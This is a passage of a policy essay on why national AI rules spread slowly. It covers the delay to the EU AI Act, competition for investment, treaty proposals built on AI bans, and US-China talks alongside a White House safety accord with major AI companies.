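The delay makes it harder to persuade other governments to copy the EU's high-risk rules. A minister in Brazil or Chile who proposes similar rules cannot point to European companies already complying with them, and opponents can ask why their country should go first. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, sees a more basic obstacle than the delay. EU technology rules used to spread while few voters or presidents paid attention to them, but he thinks AI is now too important to governments for its rules to spread that way. He advises countries without frontier developers to concentrate on how people use AI.

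American opposition has made strict rules harder to adopt. At the 2025 international AI summit in Paris, China and all the EU's member states supported a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Crum adds that American pressure and complaints from European companies and politicians led the European Commission to consider pausing parts of the AI Act.

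Governments also want AI companies to build data centres and hire people in their countries. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties, and its government says it wants Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. Britain promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but has not published a bill. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada is reluctant to pass a general AI law because it prioritises commercialising the technology.

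These may be signs of regulatory chill, though Canada might have decided against a general law even if companies couldn't have moved their investment elsewhere. Competition for investment may also lead governments to delay rules instead of weakening them. Schwab and colleagues describe governments that build institutes to study frontier models but put off deciding whether to impose duties. This satisfies voters who want action and gives investors no reason to leave.

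### Bans as a basis for a treaty

Governments could set a minimum standard by treaty without waiting for market forces, and one binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened it for signature in September 2024. Eight of the jurisdictions in the mapping negotiated or signed it. It has no provisions specific to general-purpose models, so signing it committed them to no duties for those models. Almada and Radu had warned that the EU was trying to shape this treaty around the AI Act, which would make it harder to use the treaty to correct the Act's shortcomings.

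Campaigners want an international agreement on "red lines", things that AI systems may never do and that people may never use AI to do. The AI Act looks like a natural starting point, because it has banned several practices since February 2025. For instance, companies may not build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, or use biometric data to infer people's political opinions.

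Market forces will not spread Europe's bans on AI systems. As Almada and Radu point out, a company can stop selling a banned system in Europe and keep selling it wherever it is legal. Since the company doesn't have to build a second version for Europe, it wouldn't save money by following the ban everywhere.

As models for a treaty, the bans have the advantage of being binding and fairly precise, but they mostly concern surveillance and manipulation. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, found most agreement on six subjects, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Eight of the AI Act's bans cover none of these six subjects. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions across the twenty jurisdictions. Only one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber abilities. No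 prohibition specified how capable a model must be for it to apply, and 56% did not specify who would detect a violation.

Most of the 127 also ban a use (90) rather than an ability (24). A regulator could test a model for a dangerous ability before its release, but can punish a banned use only after someone has tried it. Treaty negotiators would therefore have to write the most important clauses largely from scratch. The EU has banned AI-generated sexual images since 2 December 2026 and many countries already treat them as crimes, so negotiators would find more to copy there, but a treaty adds least where national laws already agree.

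### China and the White House accord

Developers in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so a minimum standard depends much more on those two countries than on the other twenty jurisdictions. California, New York and Illinois already have rules for the main American developers. If those laws survive, they will impose binding duties on much of the world's frontier development, whatever happens in Brazil or Japan.

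China also has binding AI rules, but they have other purposes. Since 2023 companies have had to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so, like the AI Act, they do little about models that a laboratory uses only internally.

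China's government says it wants international rules, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But Crum notes that China seemed less interested in working with other regulators after DeepSeek's success made it more confident in its own models. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and the United States announced a channel for discussing incidents. Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it does not require either country's developers to do anything.

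On 29 September, four days after that announcement, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord includes Meta and xAI, neither of which signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice, but no Chinese companies. If all six companies hire serious auditors and publish the results, the accord could establish a common practice that Congress later writes into law, as it tried to do with California's rules. It could just as easily give the White House a reason to say that no law is needed. From 2028, a company that skips its audit will be breaking the law in Illinois, whereas the accord is only a promise to the president.
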